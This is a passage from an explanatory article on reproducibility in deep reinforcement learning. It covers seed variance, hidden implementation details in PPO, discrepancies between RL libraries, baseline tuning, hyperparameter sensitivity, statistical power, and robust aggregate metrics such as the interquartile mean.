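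The choice of rule could also affect comparisons between algorithms, as the Centipede example suggested. Echevarrieta and colleagues tested only PPO, so they could not measure how often the choice would change a ranking.

### Do newer algorithms vary less?

Much of the recent evidence concerns PPO, which Henderson and colleagues had already tested in 2017. PPO's results still vary between runs despite better software and tuned settings, but this evidence does not establish whether newer algorithms have the same problem.

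Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate runs of maximum-entropy algorithms, the family that includes SAC, can produce very different policies. Even agents with similar returns may behave differently, a point for which they cite Clary and colleagues' study of variability among Atari agents. For instance, two walking robots might earn the same return with different gaits, and only one of them might cope with a push.

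A setting called the temperature, α, controls how strongly these algorithms reward varied choices. In the simplest case, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's Q-value.

Suppose the network in one run gives "left" a value of 10 and "right" a value of 11, while the network in another run has these values swapped. At a temperature of 0.5, the first agent goes right 88% of the time and the second only 12%. At a temperature of 5, the figures are 55% and 45%. A higher temperature therefore makes the agents behave more alike, but if it is too high, they act almost at random and earn little reward.

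Hussing and colleagues proved that the difference between two such policies stays below a chosen limit if the temperature rises in proportion to the disagreement between their Q-values. In practice, one run can't access another's Q-values, but many of these algorithms already train two Q-value networks side by side, so they used the disagreement between those two networks instead. Their method, QED, raises the temperature in situations where the two networks disagree and lowers it as they come to agree.

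On 18 simulated control tasks, QED made the policies from separate runs up to a hundred times more similar, by a measure that compares their action probabilities. Returns stayed competitive, though the agents needed somewhat more training data. Part of the increase is almost automatic, since any two policies look more alike when both are more random. The variance of the returns fell by only about half, which reduces the standard deviation by about 29%. Ten runs with QED would therefore give about as precise an average as twenty runs without it.

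## The same algorithm in different code and with different tuning

Running more seeds averages out random variation, but not differences caused by the code. Henderson and colleagues found that three implementations of TRPO produced very different returns, but did not identify which parts of the code were responsible. Other researchers have since investigated this for PPO, TRPO's simpler successor, by switching individual parts of the code on and off.

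### PPO's clipped objective

PPO trains a policy network, which chooses actions, and a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. After the agent collects experience, PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average action in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Large changes to the policy are risky because the advantages were estimated from the old policy's experience and may not apply to a very different policy.

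Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed maximising the average of this quantity over all the collected steps:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If r is outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clip function replaces it with the nearer end of the range. ε is typically 0.2.

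For example, suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.20, and its advantage was 5.

1. Before the update, r = 1 and the quantity is 5.
2. If training raises the probability to 0.24, then r = 1.2 and the quantity rises to 6.
3. If training raises the probability to 0.30, then r = 1.5. The unclipped term is 7.5, but the clipped term is still 1.2 × 5 = 6. The smaller of the two is 6, so the extra change brings no benefit.

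If the advantage were −5, lowering the probability below 0.16 would bring no further benefit. But if an update raised the probability to 0.30 by mistake, the full penalty would apply, making the quantity −7.5 rather than −6. Training would then push the probability back down.

Clipping seemed essential when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven MuJoCo tasks with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Versions that penalised changes to the policy instead scored between 0.62 and 0.74. A version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39, because it did extremely badly on HalfCheetah.

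### What the program added to the formula

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared OpenAI's PPO program with the paper. They found nine choices that the paper did not mention or treated as minor details, and that the TRPO programs used for comparison lacked:

- The program divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted total of past rewards.
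- It limits how far the value network's estimates can usefully move in one update (value clipping).
- It sets the networks' starting weights by a special method, with a different scale for each layer.
- On some tasks, it gradually lowers the learning rate during training.
- It rescales every number in the state to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- It cuts off extreme rewards.
- It cuts off extreme values in the state.
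- It limits the overall size of each gradient, the computed direction and amount of change in the weights.
- It uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, between the layers of both networks.

These choices can affect each other. Suppose the value network estimates a state's value at 10, but the target is 12. If value clipping uses a limit of 0.2, raising the estimate past 10.2 doesn't reduce the loss any further in this update. If reward scaling first divides the rewards by 10, the estimate is 1.0 and the target is 1.2, so the estimate can reach the target in one update.

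Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the first four choices on Humanoid and Walker2d, running five seeds for each combination and tuning its learning rate separately. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate all made a large difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest returns. They found no evidence that value clipping helped.

They then tested TRPO and PPO with and without the extra choices. Each average return in the table is based on at least 80 agents.

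| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

A paper would normally compare only the TRPO and PPO columns, and would report that PPO was 501 points better on Walker2d. The other two columns make it possible to divide this lead between the algorithm and the extras:

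1. PPO is 56 points worse than TRPO when neither has the extras, and 242 points better when both do. On average, the algorithm contributes 93 points.
2. The extras add 557 points to PPO and 259 to TRPO, or 408 on average.
3. Together, these make up the 501 points.

The same calculation gives 73 points for the algorithm and 397 for the extras on Hopper, and −68 and 288 on Humanoid. The extras therefore account for about four fifths of PPO's lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and for more than all of it on Humanoid.

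TRPO may have had an unfair advantage in the comparison with extras. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO and added a schedule for its limit on policy changes, while PPO kept OpenAI's standard combination. This could explain some of TRPO's win on Humanoid. It does not affect the comparison without extras, in which the two algorithms scored within 100 points of each other on every task.

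### Is clipping necessary?

Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of extras. This version's returns were 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, all higher than those of PPO without extras. They say that it often matched standard PPO, which slightly overstates the result, since its return on Walker2d was 13% lower.

These results are far better than the −0.39 in the original paper, probably in large part because of the learning rate. Schulman and colleagues used the same rate for every version, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned it and chose a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower without clipping than with it. Smaller steps also keep the new policy close to the old one, so clipping may be a convenient way to make larger steps safe, though it is not the only way.

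Clipping also doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves. Every update starts at r = 1, where clipping has no effect, so a large first step can carry r well outside the range. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest values of r regularly exceeded 1.2 on Humanoid. The average change in the policy stayed small, but with the extras it peaked halfway through training and then fell, while without them it tended to keep rising. The extras therefore changed how PPO controlled the size of its updates, as well as how much reward it earned.

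### Testing more than 50 choices

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, wrote a single program that covers PPO and related algorithms and has more than 50 options. Testing one option at a time can be misleading because the best learning rate, for instance, may depend on how many steps go into each update. But when they chose every option at random, the agents hardly learned anything, so they sorted the options into eight groups and randomly varied one group at a time, keeping the rest close to PPO's defaults. In total, they trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks.

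They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the returns achieved with it, roughly what someone could expect after trying 20 random configurations. Some choices that papers rarely mention turned out to be very important:

- Smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer raised returns on Humanoid by 66%. The robot's first actions are then small and nearly independent of what it observes.
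- Rescaling the state was crucial on every task except Hopper.
- Rescaling the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but made returns worse on Walker2d.
- Lowering the learning rate during training helped on four of the five tasks, but only Ant gained much, with 15% higher returns.
- Value clipping lowered returns whatever its limit.

People who copied OpenAI's program faithfully therefore copied a feature that probably did nothing or made the results worse. The finding about Walker2d also conflicts with Engstrom and colleagues' results, in which a form of value rescaling helped on that task. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because they had switched value clipping off in their experiment.

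Andrychowicz and colleagues found more support for PPO's objective than Engstrom and colleagues did. They compared six policy objectives, and PPO's was the best on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. Their starting configuration came from PPO, which may have favoured its objective, but that objective also did best on Ant and Humanoid, which the original PPO experiments had not used for tuning. The two studies do not conflict, because Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test TRPO. The simplest objectives, which do not limit changes to the policy, did worst. Limiting these changes therefore seems to matter, even if PPO's way of doing so is no better than TRPO's.

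### A catalogue of 37 details

Most of this evidence comes from robot tasks. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, gives a broader list, drawn from the history of OpenAI's program. The 37 details, which include the clipped objective, consist of 13 that apply to every task, 9 for Atari, 9 for continuous actions, 5 for networks with memory and 1 for actions with several parts.

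Some details are easy to miss. The program sets a small constant in the Adam optimizer to 0.00001, which the paper does not mention and users cannot change through the program's settings. On Atari, the program presses the fire button to start games that would otherwise not begin, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows who introduced this step. The program also divides pixel values by 255. When Huang and colleagues left out this division, the first update changed the policy enormously.

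OpenAI revised the program several times, and its results changed.

| Version of OpenAI's program | Breakout | Beam Rider | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for the 2017 paper | 275 | 1,590 | about 1,750 |
| 2018 | 114 | 1,299 | 1,669 |
| January 2020 | 409 | 2,628 | 2,149 |

Even "the official PPO score on Breakout" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who beat the 2018 score by 100 points would still be far below the 2020 score. The HalfCheetah scores are less informative because they varied a lot between runs and the 2017 experiments used an older version of the task.

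Huang and colleagues wrote their own PPO program with all the details of the 2020 version, including a known flaw in how it handles episodes that reach a time limit, and their results closely matched the original's. Other libraries that followed the 2020 version closely reported similar scores. Two programs can therefore be equivalent, but only if their developers copy much more than the published formula.

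### Five PPO programs on 56 games

Many researchers assume that well-known implementations of the same algorithm are interchangeable. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that relied on this assumption. Some replaced an algorithm's original implementation with another, and others switched between two implementations partway through their experiments.

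To test the assumption, Hundal and colleagues compared the PPO implementations in five popular libraries: OpenAI Baselines (the original), Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same hyperparameters and trained each on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game. The 1,400 runs took about 10,000 GPU hours.

Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the reference human score, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. This gap between programs that were supposed to implement the same algorithm is much larger than the improvement most new algorithms achieve over the algorithms they are compared against.

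At least part of the gap came from how the programs were set up. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's example code closely, and Tianshou's developers later confirmed that one of their examples was misleading. Tianshou's PPO code can evidently work, since Huang and colleagues list a published score of about 400 for it on Breakout, as good as the best libraries' scores. But a researcher who needs a quick baseline would probably start from the same example and get the same poor results.

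The three better programs did about equally well over all 56 games, but their scores differed significantly in nine. With 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about three significant differences by chance. Four of the nine, in Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull, also passed a threshold 56 times stricter, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

Hundal and colleagues then searched the code for causes and found three differences:

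- Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL ended every episode after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, whereas Baselines allowed longer episodes.
- The programs used different functions to limit the size of gradients.
- Only Baselines averaged gradients over several processes.

Switching off the limits on gradients in all three programs did not remove the discrepancies, and neither did switching off the averaging in Baselines. Giving Baselines the 30-minute limit removed them in three games. The table shows those three games and two of the other six.

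| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |

In Atlantis, Baselines seemed more than twice as good as the other libraries, but its agents may have had more time to score. The time limit is part of the task rather than PPO, as are the libraries' different rules about losing a life.

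Six games still differed after this change, although only the difference in Chopper Command would meet the stricter threshold. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later found two more differences, in value clipping and the handling of time limits, that might explain the remaining discrepancies. Hundal and colleagues point out that a comparison on a recommended subset of five games would have missed the discrepancies in six of the nine games.

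### Re-testing a published conclusion

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether a different implementation could change a study's conclusions. They chose the 2017 reproducibility study by Islam and colleagues because it described its settings in detail and more than 300 papers had cited it. That study had not used the original DDPG implementation. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its experiments on HalfCheetah with the Stable-Baselines3 implementation of DDPG, again with five runs per setting.

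| Setting | Best value in the 2017 study | Result with the other program |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units | No better than 100 and 100 units |
| Reward scale | 1 (no scaling) | No value was better than another |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 was again the best |

They describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, which is a strong word because no setting went from best to worst. In both cases the re-test didn't find an advantage that the original study had reported, but with only five runs it could have missed a real one. The re-test also changed both the program and the seeds, so some of the difference may be due to luck. Even so, someone who followed the 2017 advice with a different DDPG program might have gained nothing from it.

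### How Rainbow caught up with SimPLe

Two researchers can also get different results from the same code by choosing different hyperparameters. The best-known example is the comparison Kaiser and colleagues used to introduce Atari 100k. SimPLe, which trains in a learned model of the game, clearly beat Rainbow after 100,000 steps.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt this result. The past steps in Rainbow's memory are a perfectly accurate record of the game, so practising with an imperfect imitation from the same situations should not work better. They suspected that Rainbow was not using its memory enough, and changed three settings:

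- Rainbow normally waits until it has stored 20,000 steps before it starts to learn. They reduced this to 1,600.
- It normally updates its network every four steps. They made it update after every step.
- It normally adds up the rewards from three steps before it relies on its own estimate of the rest. They increased this to 20 steps.

In a short run of 100,000 steps, the first two changes alone increase Rainbow's updates almost fivefold, from (100,000 − 20,000) / 4 = 20,000 to 98,400.

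The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. It also learned from 3.2 million replayed steps, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated steps, which take longer to produce.

Kaiser and colleagues did tune their baseline, trying 12 combinations of the same three settings with five agents for each. But they tuned only on Pong and trained for up to a million steps, ten times longer than in the comparison. They chose a wait of 20,000 steps and an update every four steps, and did not try adding up rewards over more than three steps. That wait takes up 2% of a million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run. Tuning a baseline can therefore still leave it badly tuned for the comparison that matters.

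Van Hasselt and Hessel both helped develop Rainbow, so an independent check is useful. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) describes another Rainbow variant that learns more from each step. Neither this variant nor SimPLe was clearly better at 100,000 steps. The evidence that SimPLe's original lead was due to tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that Rainbow is better. But Rainbow clearly needs less computation. SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates for the reinforcement learning alone, and a full SimPLe training run took more than three weeks.

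### Do good settings carry over?

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, say that the original Rainbow was arguably tuned too closely to 200 million frames, and the retuned version too closely to 100,000 steps. They tested how far good settings carry over by varying 12 hyperparameters in two agents, the retuned Rainbow and a version of DQN, on 26 Atari games. With five seeds per setting, this took 108,000 runs. They trained both agents for 100,000 steps and also for 40 million frames, which is 100 times as long.

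A score calculated for each hyperparameter shows whether its values keep their rank when the game, the agent or the length of training changes. The ranking changes if, for example, three learning rates rank 1, 2 and 3 in one game and 3, 2 and 1 in another.

1. The largest change in rank is 2 for the first learning rate, 0 for the second and 2 for the third.
2. With three values, the largest possible change is 2, so dividing by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1.
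3. The average is about 0.67.

The score would be 0 if the order were the same in both games. Values whose results overlap share a rank, so the score is also 0 if the learning rate makes no clear difference in either game. In both cases, a researcher can probably keep the old value. A high score means the hyperparameter needs new tuning, and a comparison between algorithms may depend on who did the tuning.

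### Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

Tuning becomes harder as algorithms gain hyperparameters. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow. With just two values for each, DQN has about 66,000 combinations and Rainbow about 34 million.

Adkins and colleagues propose measuring an algorithm's sensitivity as

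average of the best score on each task − best average score of any single setting

Suppose setting X scores 0.9 on Hopper and 0.4 on Swimmer, while setting Y scores 0.7 and 0.8. A researcher who tunes each task separately will use X on Hopper and Y on Swimmer, and report an average of 0.85. A researcher who has to use one setting for both will choose Y and get 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.10, which is the part of the reported score that depends on separate tuning.

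They applied this to PPO and six variants that rescale part of its data, using simulated robots such as Ant and Hopper. They tested each algorithm on five tasks with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, running each combination 200 times per task, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. None of the variants clearly both raised the score after tuning and lowered sensitivity to the hyperparameters, although people often say that rescaling makes PPO easier to tune.

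All three methods of rescaling the advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. For two of them, sensitivity rose more than the score, so by the definition above, their best single setting must have done worse than plain PPO's. These two variants would look like improvements in a paper that tuned each task separately, but someone who wanted one setting for every robot would be better off with plain PPO.

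Adkins and colleagues found that whether plain PPO ranked above one of these variants depended on how many of the four hyperparameters they tuned for each task.

Adkins and colleagues found that rescaling the state had little effect on the tuned score, whereas rescaling the advantages raised it. Andrychowicz and colleagues, however, found that rescaling the state was crucial on most tasks and that rescaling the advantages hardly mattered. Adkins and colleagues used a different simulator and a much wider range of settings, so both results may be correct, but it would be unwise to take either as a general rule about PPO.

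### Tuning on a few lucky seeds

Tuning also involves chance, because researchers have to choose settings based on a few runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. Tuning on only a few seeds may also favour settings with erratic results. Suppose one setting has a true average return of 300 and a standard deviation of 10 between seeds, and ten others have an average of 280 and a standard deviation of 60. If a researcher tries each with three seeds, one of the ten worse settings will come first about 95% of the time. The best of the ten will typically average about 333 during tuning, then fall back to 280 with new seeds.

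Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend using one set of seeds for tuning and another for the final test. The final test then shows how well the chosen setting really performs, although it does not prevent a bad choice. They also found that automatic tuning programs often achieved better results than tuning by hand, with less computation.

Running every setting several times can help avoid bad choices, but it leaves less computing time for trying other settings. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, tuned PPO on two small tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum. Repeating the runs did not help them find settings that worked better across seeds. They recommend a version of Bayesian optimisation designed for noisy results. It builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score, using results from similar settings, so it probably needs fewer repeats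 of each one. Two small tasks are limited evidence, however, and the results are not a reason to avoid using new seeds for the final test.

The tasks used for tuning also affect the conclusions of a comparison. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated experiments in which settings were chosen on some of six tasks and algorithms were then compared on all six. The conclusions varied considerably when two randomly chosen tasks were used for tuning, and even more when the settings were chosen using three seeds instead of 100. The conclusions were noticeably more stable with three tuning tasks.

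### Good engineering, misplaced credit

One could reasonably call all this ordinary engineering. Someone who wants a robot to walk needs a program that works, whether because of the clipped objective or the starting weights. Every version of PPO also involves such choices, since every network needs some starting weights and a learning rate. Schulman and colleagues published their code, which is why others could find and test the extras. Huang and colleagues still recommend the clipped objective because it performs about as well as TRPO's and needs less computation. The saving in computation is a real advantage, though the original learning curves seemed to show a different one.

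Comparing complete programs can mislead people who are deciding which idea to adopt. On Humanoid, standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 220 points in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, so a reader might switch to PPO expecting a similar gain. But if their TRPO program already had the extras, switching would lower the score by 224 points.

Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a similar case, in which George Tucker and colleagues found that the reported gains from another proposed improvement to policy-gradient methods came from details of the code. Crediting gains to the wrong cause also affects later research. Researchers who believe that clipping made PPO successful will try to invent better forms of clipping, and may pay little attention to reward scaling or starting weights, which contributed more.

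Researchers can avoid much of this by adding a new idea to the baseline's own program, leaving everything else the same, and tuning both versions equally for the tasks and training length they will report. Hundal and colleagues also want library developers to compare their programs with each other automatically whenever the code changes, and Tianshou's developers said they already planned to. Reporting sensitivity takes less work because, according to Adkins and colleagues, a researcher who has already tried the same settings on every task can calculate it without further runs.

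## How many runs a trustworthy comparison needs

A researcher who has added a new idea to the baseline's code and tuned both versions equally still has to decide how many times to train each one. More runs make the averages more precise, but each run on a demanding benchmark takes hours or days. The right number depends mainly on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

### False positives, power and effect size

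Researchers comparing two algorithms can conclude that the algorithms differ when their true average returns are the same (a false positive), or fail to detect a real difference (a false negative). They usually call a difference significant if two equally good algorithms would have less than a 5% chance of differing by at least that much, which limits the false-positive rate to 5%. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%.

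Power depends on the effect size, which here means the true difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs. A gain of 100 points is easy to detect if the standard deviation is 20 points and hard if it is 500. The standard formula for the number of runs per algorithm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84 comes from the 80% target for power. For a difference of one standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7, so a researcher needs 16 runs of each algorithm. Halving the difference quadruples the result to 62.8, which rounds up to 63 runs of each.

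| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per algorithm for 80% power | Power with five runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 252 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 63 | 11% |
| 1 | 16 | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 79% |

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. In practice researchers have to estimate it from the same runs, and this adds one or two runs to each number in the middle column.

Few papers use close to this many runs. Jordan and colleagues note that highly cited papers, including those that introduced DDPG, TRPO, PPO, Rainbow and SAC, commonly used one, three or five seeds per task. With five seeds, a researcher has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two standard deviations, and with three seeds, at least about three. Henderson and colleagues found that the spread of PPO's returns on HalfCheetah was about a third of the average return. With that much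 spread, detecting a 10% improvement would take about 170 runs of each version.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 1,000 new ideas, of which 100 raise the return by one standard deviation and 900 do nothing. With five runs per algorithm, they will detect about 29 of the real improvements. About 45 of the useless ideas will produce a significant difference, and about half of these will look like improvements. So roughly 23 of the 52 apparent improvements, or 44%, will be false. With 80% power, that share falls to 22%.

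Real improvements also look larger than they are when only significant results are counted. With five runs per algorithm, a difference is significant only if it is at least 1.46 times the measured standard deviation. If an idea really adds half a standard deviation, the significant results will typically show about three times that gain. The same selection effect inflated the winner's score among the twenty teams, but here it exaggerates a real improvement.

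### Choosing a test

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, examined which statistical test suits reinforcement learning. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different standard deviations. It divides the gap between the averages by its estimated standard error:

t = (average₁ − average₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs, and N is the number of runs in each. The further t is from zero, the less likely it is that chance produced the gap.

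One experiment compared two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and another that adds noise to the network's weights. Over five runs each, the first averaged 3,523 with a standard deviation of 1,341, and the second averaged 4,905 with a standard deviation of 990.

1. The gap is 1,382 points.
2. Its standard error is √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5) ≈ 745.
3. So t ≈ 1.85, which gives a p-value of about 0.1, and the difference is not significant.

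A bootstrap test on the same ten runs gave a 95% interval of 795 to 2,692 points for the difference. The interval does not include zero, so the difference was significant by this test. Colas and colleagues then used ten runs of each version, and both tests showed that the second version was better (p = 0.0037 for Welch's test).

The bootstrap was right in this case, but it can also report differences that do not exist. In another example, both tests found a significant difference between two sets of five runs (p = 0.031 for Welch's test), although both sets came from the same DDPG program. To measure how often this happens, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and compared them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was only somewhat above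 5%.

Colas and colleagues therefore advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs. They also recommend a threshold stricter than 5%, and a further correction when researchers make several comparisons. Testing two equally good algorithms separately on 26 games gives a 74% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.2%.

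Researchers who estimate the standard deviation from a small pilot study often plan too few runs. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, a comparison needed 17 runs per algorithm. A pilot study with five runs could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the researcher would then plan only seven. Colas and colleagues recommend 20 runs for the pilot alone, more than most papers use for their final results.

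*Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Paris university UPMC, states that 15 seeds are generally enough. That is about right for detecting a difference of one standard deviation, but far too few for half of one. The slides also describe AdaStop, a method that adds one seed at a time until the comparison is conclusive. Repeating an ordinary t-test after every seed would make a false positive more likely, so such a method needs stricter stopping rules.

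Pairing runs by seed can also reduce the number needed. Two algorithms given the same seed may face the same difficult starting positions, and the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs only half as many runs. However, pairing doesn't help much when the seed controls little of the randomness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained an Atari agent twice on each of 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, which they attribute to variation in GPU calculations.

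### Five Atari agents with 100 runs per game

In their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested how far published rankings on Atari 100k depended on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. Two of the algorithms, DER (by van Hasselt and colleagues) and OTR, are retuned versions of Rainbow. The other three are DrQ, SPR and CURL, which learns to recognise when two altered images come from the same screen.

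Including extra runs for checks, the project took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. The researchers then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this collection to see what results a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

The published scores did not rank the algorithms reliably. They put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. CURL had also looked better than DER. Its developers had used 20 runs, more than almost anyone else, but they had reported the highest of ten test scores from each training run, a mistake that more runs would not have corrected. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

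The way developers chose settings for SUNRISE, another algorithm, also inflated its reported scores. They tried eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and reported the best average. Even if the settings make no difference, the best of eight such averages will be about 0.8 standard deviations too high. Agarwal and colleagues reproduced much of SUNRISE's lead over DER by imitating this procedure on DER with a setting that did nothing.

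Many papers summarised the 26 games by averaging the runs on each game and taking the median of those averages. The median keeps a few very high scores from dominating the result, but it depends on only the two middle games, so a little noise in their scores or a change in which games are in the middle can shift it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed about 50 to 100 runs per game, though many researchers believed 20 or 30 were enough. It took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

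The median can also be wrong on average. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.4 on another, and is equally likely to score 0 or 1 on a third. The true averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.4. With a single run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.3 on average. With five runs, it averages about 0.36. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead over DrQ.

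Agarwal and colleagues also found that, on six robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, they estimated that for several published improvements, a run of the newer algorithm had only a 50–70% chance of beating a run of the older one on a random task.

An improvement can be real even if the newer algorithm has only about a 60% chance of beating the older one. If returns follow a normal distribution, a gain of half a standard deviation on every task gives it a 64% chance. But in one comparison on Procgen, the estimated chance was 40–50%, so the claimed improvement may not have existed.

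### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. If eight runs have human-normalised scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 9.0, the IQM is the average of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.575.

1. The ordinary mean is 13.1/8 ≈ 1.64, higher than seven of the eight scores.
2. The median is halfway between 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.55.
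3. For the IQM, drop the two lowest and the two highest scores, then average the other four: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.575.

Changing one score at a time shows how the three averages differ.

| Change | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 9.0 becomes 18.0 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| 0.4 becomes 0 | 1.59 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 becomes −5.0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

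Like the median, the interquartile mean (IQM) is not skewed by an extremely high score, but it uses more of the data, so it varies less between experiments. For 26 games with five runs each, it pools all 130 scores and averages the middle half, about 65 of them. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100 runs, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

### The stratified bootstrap

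An IQM from a few runs is still uncertain, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval around it. They calculate the interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each game separately. For 26 games with five runs each, it works as follows:

1. For the first game, draw five scores at random from the five observed ones, putting each score back before the next draw. Some runs will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
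2. Do the same for each of the other games.
3. Calculate the IQM of all 130 drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the results and drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

Resampling each game separately ensures that every game contributes the same number of scores each time.

The method assumes that the observed runs are representative of new runs. With very few runs they are not, and the interval comes out too narrow. For an ordinary average, the spread of the resampled results is too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), where N is the number of runs, so the interval is about 18% too narrow with three runs and 5% with ten. On a single game, a few runs may also happen to be similar and show little of the true variation. Such errors partly cancel out over 26 games.

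Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 200 runs of DER per game. Intervals for the IQM over all games were about right with ten runs and too narrow with three. Intervals for individual games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, which agrees well with Colas and colleagues' warning about a single task.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from new runs on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to simulate a different choice of Atari games, the intervals became much wider. A narrow interval therefore does not mean the ranking would hold on a different benchmark.

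### What the IQM leaves out

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the IQM, which is that a catastrophic run can lower the mean considerably without affecting the IQM. Suppose one algorithm scores 100 in all eight runs, while another scores 110 in six runs and −500 in two. The second has the higher IQM, 110 against 100, even though a quarter of its runs fail badly and its mean is −42.5.

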